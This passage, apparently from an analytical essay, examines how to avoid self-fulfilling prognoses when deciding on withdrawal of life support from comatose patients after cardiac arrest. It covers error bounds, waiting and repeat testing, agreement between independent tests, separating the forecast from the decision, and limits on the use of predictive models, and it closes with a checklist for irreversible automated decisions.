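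Mertens and colleagues agree that withdrawal is often the right choice for the patient. They see a moral failing only when doctors and families don't acknowledge that their decision settled an outcome that had been uncertain. They worry mainly about the errors that withdrawal hides.

This concern limits Wilkinson's defense. The evidence available at the time justifies withdrawal, but routine withdrawal makes that evidence worse. Each decision could be reasonable given what doctors knew, even though the practice as a whole leads to the deaths of patients who could have recovered. Wilkinson accepts that doctors must therefore keep collecting and checking evidence about prognosis.

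### What researchers owe future patients

Mertens and colleagues propose three duties for researchers and ask peer reviewers to check that researchers meet them. One duty, when evaluating a new test, is to allow for the hidden errors of the older tests that guided patients' care. This is difficult because estimates of those errors vary widely. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the absence of a brain response to nerve stimulation in the arm, but the specificity figures that Nolan and colleagues report for the same test imply a rate of 0.2–0.3%.

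Researchers should also hide experimental results from the staff treating the patient where possible. In one review, only 9 of 73 studies reported doing this. Nolan and colleagues consider it unethical to hide brain-wave recordings or scans, which can reveal treatable complications such as seizures, but researchers have successfully hidden blood tests. If a doctor needs a hidden result to treat a patient, Mertens and colleagues would remove that patient from the data or at least report what happened. Removing these patients could also introduce bias, since doctors probably ask for extra results most often in difficult cases.

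The remaining duty is to avoid training new models on outcomes that current tests influenced, or to flag the problem clearly if that is unavoidable. Because excluding those outcomes may leave too little data, Mertens and colleagues suggest working with researchers in countries where life-sustaining treatment is rarely withdrawn. They caution that intensive care in those countries may differ in other ways, such as quality and pressure on resources.

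### What zero errors can prove

Even a study with no false positives can't show that a test is never wrong. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives among *n* recovered patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so researchers can't confidently rule out rates below

3 ÷ number of recovered patients.

In the German study of patients whose treatment continued, none of the 33 who recovered had two or more bad signs on their last tests, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as roughly 9%. In 2014, European experts counted a single test among the most robust if the upper limit on its false positive rate was below 5%, which requires more than 60 recovered patients even with no false positives. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers that Nolan and colleagues cite, 51% would accept a rate no higher than 0.1% for withdrawing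 treatment from patients who might otherwise recover. Researchers would need about 3,000 recovered patients with no false positives to show that a test met this standard.

The calculation works only if researchers could have seen the errors. In the worked example of 1,000 comatose patients, the hospital that withdrew care from everyone with a pessimistic forecast recorded no false positives among 300 recoveries. The formula gives an upper limit of 1% for the false positive rate, but the true rate is 9.6%.

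Nolan and colleagues cite two validation studies of the European rule that two bad signs make a poor outcome likely. Neither found a false positive. The upper limit on the false positive rate was 1.2% in a study mostly from Central and Northern Europe and 3.4% in one from South Korea. The Korean figure is less precise, but that study was less likely to miss false positives because doctors in it did not withdraw treatment, so patients with a wrong prognosis could still recover.

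The same formula can give an upper limit on the chance of recovery for patients with bad signs. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more bad signs had a good outcome, so the true chance for similar patients is probably below 3/413, or about 0.7%.

### Waiting and repeating tests

Waiting gives sedatives time to wear off and some injured brains time to recover. Under the European guidelines, the 72-hour wait begins when the heart restarts, and doctors should rule out lingering sedation before drawing conclusions. Under the American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), the 72 hours begin only once the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. For cooled patients, the wait therefore typically ends at least five days after the heart restarts.

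The evidence for waiting comes mainly from the matched comparisons of patients whose treatment ended early. The American Heart Association allows earlier withdrawal in some cases, such as when the patient would have wanted it or has another fatal disease. It also allows it in "clearly nonsurvivable situations", an exception that is riskier because that judgment is itself a forecast. A hospital could guard against misuse by requiring a written reason and a second opinion.

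A waiting rule also has to change what doctors do. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* examined withdrawals of life support in Adelaide, Australia, after a poor neurological forecast. For 16 of 68 patients (24%), doctors made that forecast within 72 hours of admission to intensive care, and 9 of those 16 had fewer than two signs of a poor outcome. Some patients came from other hospitals, so more than 72 hours may have passed between their hearts restarting and the forecast.

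Repeating tests can catch errors that waiting alone would miss, as it did in the German study. Nolan and colleagues recommend daily neurological examinations and blood tests at 24, 48 and 72 hours. If a patient is still unconscious after three to four days and the first CT scan showed no brain damage, they recommend another scan.

Some tests become less informative with time. According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, the most ominous brain-wave patterns appear in about 50% of patients with poor outcomes at 12 hours, 20% at 36 hours and 10% after a week. MRI scans also detect less damage after the first week. A hospital that only began testing on day seven would have fewer false alarms but would leave more families without a clear answer. Doctors can partly avoid this by doing each test when it is most useful and waiting to interpret the results together.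 If an ominous pattern later disappears, they should no longer count it as a bad sign, but its disappearance is only weak evidence of recovery.

### When waiting is worth the cost

If doctors would otherwise withdraw treatment now, waiting is worthwhile when

chance that new evidence changes the decision × value of avoiding the error > cost of delay.

Suppose a patient with one bad sign has a 6% chance of a good recovery, and the other risks are the same as in Wilkinson's example. Continuing treatment indefinitely has a value of 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, so withdrawal looks better. But suppose tests after four more days would show improvement in 20% of such patients, who have a 25% chance of a good recovery. Continuing treatment for them would have a value of 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17, so their treatment would continue. The other 80% would have only about a 1% chance, so withdrawal would still be better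 for them.

The expected benefit of waiting is 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.034. If four more days in intensive care are a tenth as bad as death after a long hospital stay, the harm from waiting is 0.03, and waiting is only just worthwhile. The table shows how two changes would affect the decision.

| Case | Chance the decision changes | Expected benefit | Cost of delay | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad sign | 20% | 0.034 | 0.030 | Yes |
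| Two bad signs | 1% | 0.002 | 0.030 | No |
| One bad sign, with a 5% risk that the delay itself leads to survival with severe impairment | 20% | 0.034 | 0.055 | No |

These numbers are invented, and a family could reasonably choose others. The calculation is still useful because it shows what the relatives disagree about. One may think the patient could still improve, and another that he would have hated a week on a ventilator. More tests could help settle whether he could improve, but not what he would have wanted.

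Doctors at a hospital that withdraws treatment early also can't easily learn how likely new evidence is to change the decision, because they rarely see later test results. They would need figures from hospitals that wait. The calculation also leaves out what doctors would learn by waiting. Including that benefit would favor waiting in close cases, but the patient, who cannot consent, would bear the burden for the sake of others. Mertens and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the interests of the current patient and those of future patients.

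### Agreement between independent tests

The European rule requires at least two of these six signs:

- no pupil or corneal reflexes
- no brain response to nerve stimulation in the arm
- one of the most ominous brain-wave patterns
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein released by damaged nerve cells
- continuous muscle jerks, lasting at least 30 minutes, within the first 72 hours
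- widespread brain damage on a CT or MRI scan

The American Heart Association likewise tells doctors not to rely on any single finding.

*Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes an analysis of more than 4,000 patients from four studies. Forecasts of a poor outcome were accurate when any two routine methods agreed, but unreliable when only one method predicted it. Nolan and colleagues strongly recommend combining tests, though they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

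Agreement between tests is most persuasive when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two tests each have a 5% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong for 0.25% of patients who would recover. If the same lingering sedative causes all the errors, both could be wrong for 5%. Sedatives can affect reflexes and brain waves but not the blood test, so when a patient has a bad reflex result, a high blood test result may add stronger evidence than a bad brain-wave pattern would.

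Running more tests also raises the chance of multiple false positives. If doctors run six independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, about 3.3% of patients who would recover will have at least two bad results. Doctors should therefore consider the normal results as well as the bad ones. Nolan and colleagues advise that a normal or only slightly raised blood level should prompt doctors to look for errors in the other tests.

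If a machine-learning model bases its forecast on tests of reflexes and brain waves, its agreement with those tests is not independent confirmation, so doctors should not count the forecast as another bad sign.

Requiring two signs leaves many patients under observation with an uncertain prognosis. The 2025 European guidelines added signs that a good recovery is likely, partly to make this group smaller.

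Better access to tests can help doctors meet the two-sign standard. After the Adelaide hospital began processing the blood test locally, the share of withdrawals supported by two signs rose from 36% to 63%. The test cost about 22 Australian dollars, compared with 188 for a brain-wave recording and 570 for an MRI. But the study included only patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, so it can't show whether the test prevented any mistaken withdrawals. Of the 28 patients tested in the later period, 26 had a high result, so the test may have mostly added support for decisions doctors would have made anyway.

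### Separating the forecast from the decision

A doctor who already thinks treatment should stop may interpret an ambiguous test pessimistically, so one safeguard is to have somebody else make the forecast. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done in TEMP-CARE, a trial comparing ways of controlling fever after cardiac arrest in a planned 3,500 patients. If a patient is still unconscious in intensive care after 72 hours, an experienced doctor who doesn't know which fever treatment the patient received gives a neurological prognosis but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

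Until they have this prognosis, the treating doctors may not withdraw life support because they presume a poor neurological outcome. They may withdraw it earlier if they learn of an advance directive or a serious illness that rules out further treatment, or if the patient has irreversible failure of several organs. These exceptions are narrower than the American ones and do not depend on a forecast of brain recovery.

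This arrangement prevents opinions about the fever treatment from influencing the forecast. The forecast can still fulfill itself, because the treating doctors receive it and can act on it. The trial doesn't compare patients with and without a separate forecaster, so it won't show whether the separation saves lives. Hospitals would need enough experienced doctors to provide outside forecasts, and those doctors would know less about the patient.

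Separating the forecast from the decision makes it easier to see which parts of the decision depend on values. Nolan and colleagues recommend discussing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment separately from neurological prognosis, and considering the patient's age, other illnesses, organ function and preferences. Similarly, a model could estimate the chance of recovery with continued treatment without recommending withdrawal.

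### Abstention and limits on use

Letting a model abstain could prevent some mistakes, but doctors may draw conclusions about the patient from the missing forecast, as some clinicians seem to have done in the experiment on withholding AI predictions. To reduce this risk, the software could display a message saying that there is no forecast, that this is not a bad sign, and when to reassess the patient. Treatment should continue in the meantime unless there is another reason to stop it.

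Developers also need a rule for when the model should abstain. Its confidence score can mislead, because a model trained on deaths after treatment was withdrawn may predict with near certainty that similar patients will die. A better rule would depend on how many similar patients doctors had kept treating. To support the claim that the chance of recovery is below 1%, a hospital would need about 300 such patients with no recoveries. For rare injuries, the model would nearly always have to abstain.

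Hospitals should also limit a model to the use researchers tested. A test's accuracy can depend on the setting. In most studies, the most ominous brain-wave patterns had false positive rates near zero, but the rate was 7% in a large international trial where local staff read the recordings. A test that helps predict one outcome may also be no help in predicting the opposite one. The American Heart Association says that absent reflexes may support a poor prognosis, but that intact reflexes are not useful for predicting a good one.

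The limits on a model's use should cover the kind of patient, the time of the forecast, the people using it and the decision it informs. Evidence from patients at 72 hours doesn't justify using the model at 24 hours, and a model tested for planning rehabilitation may not be safe for deciding whether to end life support. These limits leave some patients without a forecast, and the hospital has to test the model again before extending its use.

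### A checklist for irreversible decisions

The checklist below applies to any automated judgment that leads to an irreversible act. "Evidence" means that data support the rule in at least one setting, usually coma care, not that a trial has shown it saves lives.

| Before acting | Basis |
|---|---|
| State what is likely to happen with and without the irreversible act. | Argument |
| Check the forecast on people for whom nobody took that act, and report the highest error rate the data allow. | Evidence that routine records can hide errors |
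| Set an earliest time for the act, and require a written reason for any exception. | Evidence for waiting in coma care; argument for the written reason |
| Repeat tests whose results may change, if the answer could alter the decision enough to justify the delay. | Evidence for repeating coma tests; argument for weighing the delay |
| Require agreement between tests that are unlikely to share the same error. | Evidence in coma care; argument elsewhere |
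| Have one person make or check the forecast and another decide, using the affected person's values where relevant. | Argument |
| If the model abstains or the evidence conflicts, choose the more reversible option and set a date for review. | Argument, with experimental evidence that people can misread a missing prediction |
| Use the model only for the people, time and decision for which researchers tested it. | Evidence that accuracy varies between settings |
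| Record the forecast, the action and the reason, so that others can look for harm later. | Argument |
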